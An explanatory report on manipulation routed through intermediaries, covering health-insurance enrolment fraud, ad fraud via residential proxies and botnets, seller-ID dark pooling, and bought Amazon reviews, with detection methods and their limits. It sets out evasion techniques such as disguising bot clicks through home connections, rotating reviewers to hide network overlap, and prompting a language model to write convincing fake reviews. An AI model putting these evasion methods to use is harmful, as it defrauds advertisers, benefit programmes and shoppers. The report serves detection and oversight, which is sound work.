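# Detecting Manipulation Routed Through Intermediaries in AI-Administered Decision Systems

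## What does it mean to manipulate a decision through intermediaries?

Software now prices advertisements, ranks products, checks claims for public benefits and sorts the comments that people send to government agencies. Someone who wants to manipulate one of these decisions can stay out of view and have other people, firms or machines send in inputs that each look ordinary. This is often easier than breaking into the software.

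A US fraud case from February 2026 had most of the elements of manipulation through intermediaries. Cory Lloyd ran an insurance brokerage and Steven Strong ran a marketing company, and each received 20 years in prison. *President of insurance brokerage firm and CEO of marketing company sentenced* (IRS, 2026) describes how street marketers working for the two men approached people who were homeless, unemployed, addicted or mentally ill. The marketers sometimes bribed them to sign up for health insurance that the federal government pays for in full. Many had too little income to qualify, so sales staff used misleading scripts to get them to say they would try to earn the minimum. An insurer paid Lloyd commissions for the enrolments, Lloyd paid Strong for the referrals, and the government paid at least $180 million in subsidies.

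A *principal* is the person or organisation that wants the decision changed and pays for or directs the manipulation. Lloyd and Strong were the principals in this case. An *intermediary* is any person, account, device or firm that stands between the principal and the decision system, knowingly or not, such as the street marketers and the people they signed up. A *decision system* is software, with or without human review, that turns submitted inputs into an approval, a payment, a ranking or a score. Here it was the federal health insurance marketplace, where Americans apply for subsidised plans. *Laundered manipulation* is influence that passes through intermediaries so that the inputs to the decision system do not reveal its common source.

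One person can hold two roles. Lloyd directed the scheme, and his licensed brokerage made it look respectable. A broker who files false claims purely for his own commission is a principal whose clients are the intermediaries, even if none of them know about the claims.

### Why automated decisions invite it

A clerk who received forty applications from the same shelter in one morning, all with the same expected income, would probably ask why. Software that checks applications one at a time would not detect the pattern, because it compares each application only with the rule.

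Most decision systems treat their inputs as independent. They count a review as one shopper's opinion and a comment as one citizen's view, but adding these up makes sense only if different people produced them on their own. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, traces manipulation to this adding up, because users who act in unison can move the total. It also points out that the result can look like success, because coordinated activity raises engagement, user numbers and revenue, which platforms already try to raise.

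Software also applies one rule to everybody, so anyone who learns of a gap in the rule can exploit it until somebody changes the rule, whereas a corrupt clerk can approve only the applications they handle. The insurance marketplace relies on an automated hub that checks an applicant's details, such as Social Security number and estimated income, against government records, and asks for documents where they do not match. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, tested it with 20 fictitious applicants. Eighteen still had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies, according to Bagdoyan's (2025) testimony, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*. As Bagdoyan says, 20 applicants are too few to give a rate for the whole programme.

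Applicants rarely deal with the system directly. According to GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), most enrolments in the federal marketplace go through private websites, where an insurance agent typically fills in the application for the client.

### Five kinds of intermediary

Intermediaries differ in what they conceal, and therefore in what an investigator has to recover.

| Kind | Example | What it hides |
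|---|---|---|
| Unwitting devices | A television box that rents out its owner's internet connection | The location of the person behind the traffic |
| Paid participants | A shopper who posts a five-star review in return for a refund | Motive |
| Recruited claimants | A homeless man who takes a bribe to enrol in an insurance plan | The identity of whoever profits from the claim |
| Licensed agents who abuse access | A broker who switches a stranger's plan to collect the commission | Motive, and the client's lack of consent |
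| Software personas | Two hundred accounts with separate names and one operator | Common control |

The owner of a device usually doesn't know it is involved. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports on Android boxes that came with malware preinstalled. The malware carried out advertising fraud and opened the owners' home connections to residential proxies, services that send a customer's internet traffic through other people's homes.

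Paid participants and recruited claimants are both real people. Paid participants provide an opinion and normally know about the payment, while recruited claimants provide their identity or eligibility and may believe that the offer is genuine.

Licensed agents who abuse their access are a difficult case because they need the same access for honest work. GAO found that the agency in charge of the marketplace checks agents' licences but does not restrict a consumer's records to the agent already attached to that consumer's plan. Its checks on consent are also weak. Complaints tied to confirmed unauthorised enrolments and plan switches grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2025.

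Generative AI changes software personas more than any other kind of intermediary. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) records concern about coordinated AI agents in influence operations. The concern makes sense because a program that writes new text for every account no longer leaves the repeated wording that exposed older networks.

Real schemes mix different kinds of intermediary. Lloyd and Strong used both recruited claimants and a licensed brokerage. Someone running fake accounts also has good reason to rent home internet connections, because two hundred accounts at one IP address would attract attention.

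### Three things that resemble it

An applicant who games a rule alone is the easiest case to distinguish from manipulation through intermediaries. A self-employed woman who reports slightly less income to stay under a limit may be lying, and computer scientists model such behavior as a game. But she is the person named on the application and wants the benefit for herself, so there is no hidden common source to find.

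Honest help is much harder to distinguish, because in the data it can look the same as a dishonest broker's work. A good adviser files many applications from one office and reuses wording that has worked before. Payment does not distinguish the two either, because honest agents earn commissions, though the marketplace also has navigators, who help people apply and are not allowed to take compensation for selling plans. Help is honest when the client wants the application filed and the facts in it are true. If the file listed everyone involved, and on what terms, an honest adviser's client would still get the benefit, but the people whom Strong's marketers bribed would not.

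Confusing the two causes harm. In September 2026 Mehmet Oz, head of the agency that runs the marketplace, announced that it would admit no new brokers for six months. The freeze stops honest newcomers along with dishonest ones, and it now faces a lawsuit, as the radio programme Marketplace reported in *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment* (2026).

Another case is genuine collective action. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said that the company would not have treated this as *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, the industry's term for accounts that act together while deceiving others about who they are or that they are connected. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza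 and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the teenagers had used no fake accounts and had not set out to mislead Facebook's users. The action was not entirely genuine, because the reservations were insincere, but nobody had hired the teenagers and they were pursuing their own aim. Tulsa is best described as manipulation without laundering. A clearer example of genuine collective action is the small investors who organised on Reddit in January 2021 to drive up the price of GameStop shares at the expense of hedge funds.

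### Coordination, inauthenticity and fraud

These cases are confusing partly because three properties tend to occur together. *Coordination*, as a detector measures it, means that inputs resemble one another more than they would if their senders had acted independently. *Inauthenticity* means that senders misrepresent who they are or hide that they are connected. *Fraud* means that someone makes a false statement to get something they have no right to.

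Coordination, inauthenticity and fraud can each occur without the others. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of activists who coordinate openly and an ill-intentioned user who runs one fake account alone. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their names from governments that might have punished them, which was inauthentic in the technical sense but defrauded no one. A man who invents a dependent child on his own benefit form commits fraud alone and under his real name. Lloyd and Strong's scheme was coordinated and fraudulent, but the people it enrolled were real and would have passed a check that they existed.

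Social media researchers usually write about harm, while benefit administrators write about fraud. Harm is harder to define because, as Mannocci and colleagues observe, a boycott looks harmful to its target and justified to its supporters. For fraud, eligibility rules at least establish in advance which claims are false.

*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) usefully treats concealment as a separate question. Under its scheme, bots that openly spread sound health advice are unlikely to count as strategic misrepresentation, even though they are automated and coordinated. A community that covertly swings another community's online poll is likely to count, even if everyone in it is real. Laundered manipulation is similar to the poll case, since every individual input can be true and the deception lies in how the inputs got there.

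Detectors usually measure only coordination. Mannocci and colleagues explain that most methods start from people's actions because these leave a record, while identity and intent can be concealed. Cinelli and colleagues, for instance, used about 11 million tweets on the 2019 British election to compare accounts by the posts they had retweeted, giving less weight to widely shared posts. They ranked pairs of accounts by similarity and classed every account in the top 1% of pairs as coordinated, without measuring whether the accounts were honest. The same researchers note that the field has had good results in detecting coordination but only limited ones in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

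Such methods produce a *network*, a set of points with links between some of them. In a network of accounts, a link joins two accounts that behave alike. In a network of applications, it might join two forms that share a bank account, a phone number or a helper. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, built a network of accounts from 4.5 million tweets. For each account, they listed the words, web links, hashtags and images it used and the accounts it retweeted. They then linked the accounts with the most similar lists, discarded all but the very strongest links, and kept clusters of at least six accounts. Deciding how strong a link must be before coincidence is no longer a good explanation is a separate statistical problem.

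Elmas and colleagues found 11 groups with 541 accounts in total, and read what the groups had posted. Only three groups posted misleading claims that were widely retweeted. Most of the others were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals, so anyone who treated coordination as a sign of harm would have misjudged most of the groups. One group had posted, word for word, a ceasefire appeal from an open campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby. Its accounts had written almost nothing else and retweeted heavily, which made the researchers suspect a network of bots, though they could not confirm it. The campaign may therefore have had fake supporters, even though its sponsor was named and its cause was lawful.

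### How to judge a detector

A *false positive* is an honest person or input that a detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly manipulated, and *recall* is the share of manipulated cases that the detector flags. Improving one usually worsens the other. Elmas and colleagues faced this trade-off when they used software to recognise copies of the same picture. They chose a strict cut-off. In a sample they labelled by hand, 98% of the pairs below the cut-off were copies or near-copies, but the software found only 48% of all the copies and near-copies. A looser cut-off would have found more of them but also wrongly matched more pairs.

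That compromise does little harm with pictures. In a benefit programme, poor recall keeps money going to the wrong people, and poor precision makes eligible people wait for their payments or give up. On social media, the honest people at risk are often campaigners, and *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) lists the silencing of activism among the dangers of detection. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because nobody has a list of the frauds that went unnoticed.

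Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are manipulated. Where manipulation is rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if the detector seldom errs, because there are many more honest people it could wrongly flag. A claim that a detector is "95% accurate" therefore means little to a programme that does not know its base rate.

An invented benefit programme, used here to illustrate these terms, receives 100,000 applications a year. Of these, 40,000 come through 2,000 *helpers*, meaning anyone, honest or not, who prepares or files applications for others. Of the 100,000 applications, 1,000 are fraudulent. Twelve of the helpers are dishonest brokers who file 50 of these fraudulent applications each, or 600 in total. The programme's staff can count the applications and the helpers, but they do not know which applications are fraudulent or which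 helpers are the dishonest brokers.

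## How does advertising fraud hide who is behind the traffic?

In online advertising, the intermediaries are mostly machines. While a page loads, software chooses which advertisement to show and how much to pay for it, assuming that a person is about to look at the page. A fraudster who can make a program pass for a person at home gets paid for advertisements that no person sees.

### How a page view becomes a payment

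When someone opens a news site, the site (the *publisher*) usually has space on the page to sell. A supply-side platform, which works for publishers, offers the space at an automated auction called an ad exchange. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, bid based on what they know about the visitor and the site, and the winner's ad appears on the page. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes this sequence and adds that the same space is often sold and resold in several auctions. The advertiser pays for each showing of the ad, called an *impression*. The firms in between take a cut, and the publisher gets the rest. In some campaigns, the advertiser pays for clicks instead.

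Since publishers earn by the view or the click, they can earn more by faking visitors. Both a website and fake visits are easy to buy. In 2016 the consultant Shailin Dhar bought a website, filled it with stolen content, added advertising code and paid a shady vendor for visits from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Dhar was testing fraud detectors, but a fraudster would do much the same and keep the revenue. In that case the site's owner would be the principal, and the traffic vendor and the hijacked computers would be the intermediaries. If the vendor instead sells bots to a publisher who believes they are people, the vendor is the principal.

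Intermediaries have little reason to look closely at the traffic. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* that ad networks earn a fraction of every winning bid, while the advertisers who fund the chain cannot check who saw their ads. They also cite an estimate that fraud takes nearly a quarter of the more than $300 billion that marketers spent online in 2023. Any such estimate is shaky because it has to include undetected fraud.

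Not every bot is fraudulent. Search engines and archives use bots to read web pages, and ads load for those bots too. The industry therefore uses the term *invalid traffic* for any activity that advertisers should not be billed for, whatever the motive. AI agents have added to this traffic. In tests by the verification firm DoubleVerify, reported by the trade news site PPC Land, AI bots made 15% of the clicks in campaigns without protection. Many of those bots had no sponsor who stood to gain from the clicks.

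### One fake click, from server to advertiser

Suppose the owner of a junk news site rents a server in a data centre and runs a program there that opens his pages in a browser and clicks on the ads. If the program connected directly, the ad companies would record a data centre's IP address, and they have shared lists of such addresses for more than a decade. Google (2015) added its own list to an industry blacklist that Facebook, Yahoo and others also supported. So he rents a residential proxy, which routes the clicks through somebody's home internet connection.

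| Stage | What happens | What a filter can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Server to proxy company | The program sends its request to the company's gateway | Nothing, because the ad system is not involved yet |
| Proxy company to home | The company relays the request to a television box in a stranger's living room | Nothing |
| Home to website | The box connects to the site and the page opens | The home's IP address and the browser's description of itself |
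| Auction | Platforms offer the space and bid on it | The same details, if the seller passes them on, and the account that will receive the money |
| Ad loads | Code inside the ad runs in the fraudster's browser | Signs of automation, and oddities in the device's details |
| Click | The program clicks and the advertiser's page opens | Behaviour, such as how the pointer moved |

The IP address that reaches the filter belongs to a household that had nothing to do with the click. Even that address may be missing at the auction, because sellers are encouraged but not required to include it and the browser description when they ask for bids, according to a statement from the Media Rating Council, which accredits advertising measurement (*MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid*, 2025).

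A filter can reject traffic before the bid or after the ad has loaded. According to Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality*, the company never buys traffic that it rejects before the bid, credits advertisers for traffic that it rejects later, and gives the visitor no sign of either. The Media Rating Council requires the later check and urges caution about the earlier one. A fraudster whose bots stop getting ads can work out which ones failed, change them and try again. He learns much less if the ads still load and the traffic is rejected afterward in the accounts.

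### How home devices are enrolled

Fraudsters can now rent other people's internet connections to disguise their traffic, but earlier ones had to build the disguise themselves. Methbot, exposed in 2016, ran on data-centre servers whose IP addresses its operators had falsely registered as home connections. DoubleVerify (2025), which supplied evidence against Aleksandr Zhukov, the man behind Methbot, describes his 2021 conviction as one of the few won against an advertising fraudster. 3ve, which US authorities broke up in 2018, used more than a million infected computers.

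Most no-name television boxes sold on the big shopping sites either come with proxy software installed or require users to install it before they can stream anything, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site of security reporter Brian Krebs. People often buy the boxes to watch pirated films and sport.

Other devices join when their owners install an app. Proxy companies supply app developers with a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made block of code that relays strangers' traffic in the background. Spur, a firm that tracks proxies, found such code in 42% of the apps available for LG televisions and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. These percentages give unpopular apps the same weight as popular ones, so they do not show how many televisions are affected.

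Other people agree to share their home connections for money. One company, DSLRoot, was paying a self-described member of the US Air National Guard $250 a month to keep two laptops plugged into a home connection. KrebsOnSecurity wrote about the arrangement in August 2025 as an example of the threat from "legal botnets". Google (2026) warns against apps that pay for "unused bandwidth", which it calls a primary way for malicious proxy networks to grow. People who take the money know that strangers are using their connection but can't know what for. Their consent does little to help the advertiser, and their household's own traffic may start to look suspicious to websites.

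### The 2026 takedowns, and why the networks came back

In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, which had advertised itself as the world's leading proxy provider, with more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily (The Hacker News, 2026). IPIDEA sold access under 13 brand names, and Google removed hundreds of apps containing IPIDEA's code, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red*. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using IPIDEA's home connections, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. These groups broke into companies' online software, among other activities, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

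NetNut was next, when the FBI seized hundreds of web domains tied to the service on July 2. NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on the Nasdaq. Security firms had concluded in June that NetNut got its home connections from a botnet called Popa. Google estimated that the network had at least two million devices and counted 316 separate clusters of malicious activity using it in one week of June. Alarum said it would cooperate with investigators, and its shares lost about two thirds of their value within a week.

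The counts of 550 and 316 cover spies and criminals of many kinds, and Google did not say how many were committing advertising fraud. KrebsOnSecurity lists ad fraud among the main uses of NetNut's connections, alongside bulk copying of websites and account takeovers. So the takedowns removed something that ad fraudsters rely on, but nobody has published a measure of how much fake traffic disappeared as a result.

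Part of the network's capacity came back quickly. Google found that when a proxy company loses its own devices, it starts buying connections from its competitors, as IPIDEA did in the months after January. This works because customers rent access to a gateway and do not care whose home connections it uses. A company that has lost its botnet still has its brand, software and paying customers, and its rivals are willing to sell to it. Many brands were already resellers. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google as finding "significant overlaps" between the home connections that different networks offered.

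Resale also means that a takedown can help a competitor. Benjamin Brundage, who founded the proxy-tracking firm Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity that NetNut became much more popular after the action against IPIDEA. He expected NetNut's removal to have a big impact because so many resellers depended on it. That seems plausible, although Google was more cautious and said that lasting disruption would require action against several connected providers at once. Google's automatic protection also cannot clean the cheap television boxes, because it doesn't cover the unofficial versions of Android they run. The boxes therefore stay in people's homes, where someone else could take control of them.

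### What detectors look for, and what defeats them

The oldest method is *address reputation*: if an address has sent bots before, distrust it. It works well against data centres. Against home connections it runs into two problems. IPIDEA advertised 69,000 new addresses a day, so a list goes out of date almost at once. And honest people share addresses with the bots. A mobile operator may put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) used traffic data from a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages on behalf of other sites, and found that over 40% of traffic came from under 2% of active addresses, where sharing on this scale was concentrated. Blocking one of them to stop a bot could shut out a great many honest visitors. (Anonymous credentials are one proposed substitute for address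 reputation.)

Detectors also examine the device and its behaviour. A basic bot may be identifiable from its *user agent*, the line of text that tells a website which browser is visiting. Other bots copy the user agent of an ordinary browser, so detectors look for inconsistent details, such as a supposed iPhone with a screen size that no iPhone has. They can also record how the visitor scrolls and moves the pointer. Bot makers respond with tools that hide the signs of automation, including a browser plug-in that DoubleVerify says is widely recommended. When the fraud runs on a hijacked device itself, many of the details are genuine.

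Timing can expose the relay. Before a secure page loads, the website and the visitor exchange one set of messages to open a connection and another to set up encryption. With many residential proxies, the device in the home answers the first set, but the fraudster's browser has to answer the second from much further away, which takes longer. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) reports that the gap between the two response times is often large enough to identify proxy traffic. I expect this to fail when the bot runs on the home device, because there is no relay to measure. A gap also proves only that a relay exists, not that the traffic is fraudulent, since an employee behind a company's proxy server can produce one too.

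Planted test traffic lets researchers measure a detector's recall, which is usually impossible to measure. If they send only bots to a website, every visitor that the detector accepts as human is a miss. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), researchers ordered traffic from 20 bot services in late 2023 and received 507,080 visits to a site built for the purpose, where two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified each visit. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), which reviews this literature, puts the overall share that got through at 45–53%.

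Individual services differed widely from these averages. One got 11% of its bots past DataDome and all of them past BotD, while another got 75% past DataDome and 10% past BotD. If a website relies on a single detector, a fraudster can choose a service that evades it. The researchers proposed a set of rules that look for contradictory device details, which cut evasion by a little under half. The test included no human visitors, so it did not measure how many honest people the two detectors would have turned away.

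### How much do the verification firms miss?

Advertisers pay specialist firms to keep their ads away from bots. The three best known are DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security. In March 2025 a smaller company, Adalytics, published the most detailed public test of their work, *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. Adalytics sells a competing service, so it is not neutral, but others can look up much of its evidence in public records.

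Adalytics avoided having to guess which visitors were bots by using years of browsing records from three known bots, none of which was run to earn advertising money. HTTP Archive's bot, which studies how websites are built, identifies itself as a bot in its user agent and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. URLScan's bot checks websites for security threats and usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. The third belonged to a company that Adalytics did not name. The records showed which ads each bot had received and, on some sites, how a tool that IAS sells to publishers had labelled the visit.

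That tool labelled URLScan's bot as human 77% of the time in a sample covering more than 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024. It labelled HTTP Archive's self-declared bot as human 16% of the time. Sometimes it gave both answers for one visit. On a Swiss news page in 2022, it returned "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times. Ads also reached bots that the tool had correctly identified. PPC Land quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings, comparing the task to recognising a sock puppet that holds up a sign saying it is one.

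Integral Ad Science replied that it had classified both bots as invalid or low-value traffic, and that outsiders cannot infer its final decisions from the labels visible on a page. It added that URLScan's addresses keep changing and that its models need enough evidence before blocking, to avoid false positives. This common trade of recall for precision is a fair defence for missing a disguised bot, but it does not explain why a bot that announces itself should ever pass as human.

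DoubleVerify examined the 115 examples in which Adalytics showed ads reaching bots. It found none of its own code in 62 of them, and 10 were too old for its records. It said that in the other 43, it had recognised the bot after the ad loaded and removed the impression from the count that advertisers pay for. It added that over 90% of the examples involved URLScan, and that Adalytics had wrongly presented URLScan as a declared bot. The Media Rating Council said in verification firms' favour that they supply warnings, but the buying and selling platforms decide whether to show the ad. It also disclosed that it had never audited the IAS publisher tool.

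The dispute is mainly about billing. Adalytics said that its clients' log files and invoices suggested that advertisers had been billed for ads shown to declared bots. DoubleVerify denies this and sued for defamation and false advertising. In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland let most of the case proceed despite some doubts about the evidence, according to the legal blog post *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). The ruling came too early in the case to settle who was right about the billing.

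The 77% is best read as how often one tool missed one disguised but harmless bot while the page was loading. The share of fraud that advertisers pay for could be lower, because later checks catch some bots, or higher, because real fraudsters try harder. Dhar's study is still the closest thing to a test with real fraudulent traffic. IAS identified 17% of the botnet visits that Dhar bought, but that was almost a decade ago.

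### Registers of sellers

These methods all examine the visitor, but the industry can also check the intermediaries. Its trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, introduced two public registers after *domain spoofing* became common. In domain spoofing, fraudsters offer ad space on a junk site under the name of a respectable one.

A publisher posts a file called ads.txt on its website that lists each exchange allowed to sell its ad space, along with the publisher's account number, or *seller ID*, at that exchange. An exchange posts a file called sellers.json that lists who gets paid under each seller ID. Bid requests should also include a list of every firm that has handled the sale. Before bidding, a buyer can check that the publisher authorised the seller and that each firm in the chain recognises the one before it. These checks require no data about the person viewing the page.

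A seller ID belongs to an organisation, which may own many websites, and this weakens the checks. Vekaria and colleagues give the example of a sports site that lets an unrelated low-quality site use its ID in return for a share of the revenue. The low-quality site lists the ID in its own ads.txt, the exchange confirms that the ID is genuine, and the checks succeed. If a buyer rejected every site whose name differs from the account holder's, it would also exclude the sports site's real subsidiaries. The industry calls the sharing of an ID between unrelated sites *dark pooling*. Intermediaries can also cause it when they sell space for many small publishers under one ID.

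Vekaria and colleagues (2022) found nearly 80,000 cases of shared IDs in the two registers. Many were probably legitimate, so they examined well-known misinformation sites and used network traffic to confirm that these used 297 pools across 38 exchanges. Ads from 55 reputable brands appeared on the sites, and most of the companies that replied had not known their ads were there. The registers had failed to stop the practice, but they allowed three academics to find it from outside.

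For their later study, Vekaria and colleagues spent nine months emailing about 1,700 publishers, 644 ad networks and 635 advertisers about dark pools that involved them. Ad networks were the most responsive and publishers the least. Of the ad networks notified, 81.6% fixed dark pools in their own network, even though pooling brings them business.

Even an accurate register cannot show whether a visitor is human. The junk news site in the earlier example could list every seller correctly and still fill its pages with bot traffic. But its seller ID would lead investigators to the account that received the money, and they could try to trace payments from there to the sponsor. The IP address would lead them only to a household with a cheap television box.

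## How are fake reviews bought, and what gives the buyers away?

Unlike advertising fraudsters, who need software that passes for a person, sellers who buy product reviews can hire real people. These reviewers order the product, receive it at home and review it from their own accounts. The best evidence on this trade is about Amazon, because researchers were able to watch its sellers arrange the deals.

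### The refund deal

A seller who wants five-star reviews posts pictures of the product in a private Facebook group. An interested person messages the seller privately, buys the product on Amazon at the normal price and gives it five stars. Once the review is up, the seller refunds the price, the sales tax and PayPal's fee through PayPal, and sometimes adds a commission. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) found about 23 such groups a day between March and October 2020. The groups averaged 16,000 members, and sellers posted about 568 requests a day in each.

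The seller is the principal here and the reviewer is the intermediary. Amazon can check the review and find nothing wrong, because the account belongs to a real shopper and the purchase really happened, so the review carries Amazon's "verified purchase" label. The seller and reviewer make their agreement in Facebook messages and the refund goes through PayPal, so Amazon sees neither. The reviewer also has good reason to write convincingly, because sellers are paying for reviews that get past Amazon's filters.

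Some sellers openly give away products in return for reviews. The reviewer discloses the gift and can give any number of stars, so readers can discount the review.

Every request the researchers saw was for praise of the seller's own product. Attacking a rival costs more, because the seller has to pay the rival's full price for each bad review. Any sales the rival loses may also go to other competitors.

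Nobody has a reliable count of fake reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* reports estimates from 4% to more than 30% of all reviews. The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in a year, more than one in ten of the reviews it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That figure excludes any fakes Trustpilot missed.

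### Products that share reviewers

Training a fake-review detector requires examples of fakes. Researchers have often paid people to write some, or used the reviews that a platform's own filter had caught, which leaves out the fakes the filter missed. He and colleagues instead looked for products whose sellers bought reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, their research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 of the products advertised in the Facebook groups. For comparison, they used 2,714 competing products that appeared most often in the same Amazon search results around the time of the first Facebook post.

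They then built a network of products, linking any two that shared a reviewer. The products with bought reviews clustered together because their sellers hired from the same limited group of people.

A rough calculation shows how much hiring from the same group can increase the overlap between two products' reviewers. About 6.1 million people had written reviews in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category. If two products each had 50 reviewers drawn at random from them, they would share 50 × 50 ÷ 6,100,000 reviewers on average, or about 0.0004, and only about one pair of products in 2,400 would share any. If both sellers hired their 50 reviewers from one Facebook group of 16,000, the average would be 0.16, and about one pair in seven would share at least one reviewer. Honest products overlap more than random draws would suggest, because people who buy a cake tin also buy cooling racks. A fair test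 therefore has to compare products of the same kind.

He and colleagues calculated four numbers for each product:

- *Degree* is the total number of reviewers it shares with other products.
- The *clustering coefficient* is the share of its neighbours that are also linked to each other. A product with ten neighbours has 45 pairs of neighbours, and if 30 of those pairs are linked, the coefficient is 0.67.
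- *Eigenvector centrality* is high when a product's neighbours are themselves well connected.
- *PageRank* is similar, but a neighbour with many links counts for less.

### How well the network identifies buyers

The researchers trained a *random forest*, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with different kinds of evidence.

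| Evidence | AUC | Buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, all four measures | 0.89 | 80% | 16% |
| Network, best two measures | 0.88 | 79% | 17% |
| Metadata, such as review dates and star ratings | 0.87 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.86 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.59 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything combined | 0.93 | 83% | 12% |

*AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen product that bought reviews than to a randomly chosen comparison product. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The combined model classified 86% of products correctly. The "93% accurate" reported by UCLA Anderson Review is the AUC, not the share classified correctly.

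The network barely outperforms metadata, and the model that used only words flagged the fewest comparison products. The case for the network therefore depends mostly on whether it is harder to fool, which the test did not measure.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate. More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews. If only one in twenty products in a marketplace had them, the combined model, with the same error rates, would wrongly flag almost three products for every one it flagged correctly. The error rate may be lower than measured, since some of the comparison products could have had bought reviews the researchers missed.

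A platform may have no list of known buyers to learn from, so He and colleagues also tried a method that needs none. An algorithm sorted all of the roughly 65,000 products in Home & Kitchen, which had 11 million reviews, into 20 groups by their metadata and network measures. Two of the groups held 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the likely buyers. In one of them, 83% of the products were likely buyers. These two groups differed from the rest only in their network measures.

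This is weaker evidence than the first test. The researchers did not know who had bought reviews in this larger set, so they used their own trained model to identify likely buyers. That model relies heavily on the same network measures that formed the groups, so some agreement was inevitable.

He et al. think Amazon should act against sellers, whereas it has mostly pursued reviewers. They prefer lowering suspected products in the search results to banning them, because a ban would be a severe penalty for an honest seller whom the model wrongly flagged. A ban would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for a rival's product to get the rival thrown off the site. The network shows which product received the reviews, and that product's seller is usually the principal, but if a rival bought them, the network would implicate the wrong seller.

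### Can a seller hide the overlap?

A seller can easily ask for different wording or spread reviews over several weeks. He et al. argue that shared reviewers are much harder to hide, because relatively few people are willing to write fake reviews. They had no data on sellers who were trying to hide shared reviewers, but we can estimate what doing so would take.

A bigger pool of reviewers makes the sellers harder to detect, because the expected overlap between two products is inversely proportional to the number of people the sellers can hire. If the sellers drew on all 23 groups, and nobody belonged to more than one, the pool would be 368,000 people and the average overlap in the earlier example would drop from 0.16 to 0.007. That is still about 17 times the figure for random Home & Kitchen reviewers, but detecting it would require examining many more products.

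Rotating reviewers among products gives a broker only limited protection. Suppose a broker serves 1,500 products that need 50 reviews each, and every reviewer writes ten. The broker needs 7,500 reviewers and could try to assign them so that no two products share more than one. This would defeat a detector that looks for pairs of products with several reviewers in common. But each reviewer still links a product to nine others, so every product has 450 links however the reviewers are assigned. Under this arrangement, those links connect it to nearly a third of the broker's other clients.

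The broker would have to use each person less often. If each person wrote two reviews, a product would have only 50 links, and nothing about the reviewers would stand out, since Home & Kitchen reviewers write 1.8 reviews on average. The broker would now need 37,500 reviewers, five times as many. Recruiting them would take more work, but not a prohibitive amount, given that a single Facebook group has 16,000 members. Platforms also tend to be more suspicious of accounts with few reviews, as He and colleagues point out, so a broker who uses each account less may lose more reviews to other filters.

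So the signal is hard to erase, but a well-organised broker could probably weaken it a great deal. Sellers who hire separately would find this harder, because they don't know whom the others have hired. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, finds that brokers have kept up with better detection by evading it in more sophisticated ways.

### Why the wording is a poor guide

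Language models have made it much harder to recognise a fake review by reading it. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested this with 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 generated with OpenAI's o1 model. After studying how real customers write, they told the model to copy the slang, uneven lengths and spelling mistakes, with about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

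Three hundred adults in the UK then judged which reviews were real. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models given the same task did no better, but they made different mistakes. People distrusted praise and were easily fooled by fake complaints, while the models tended to classify most reviews as real.

The test used only fifty reviews from one shopping category, and the models had no special training for the task. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained to spot machine-written reviews did well. Other studies they cite suggest that such detectors can fail when the model that produced the text is unknown, and a fraudster can easily switch models.

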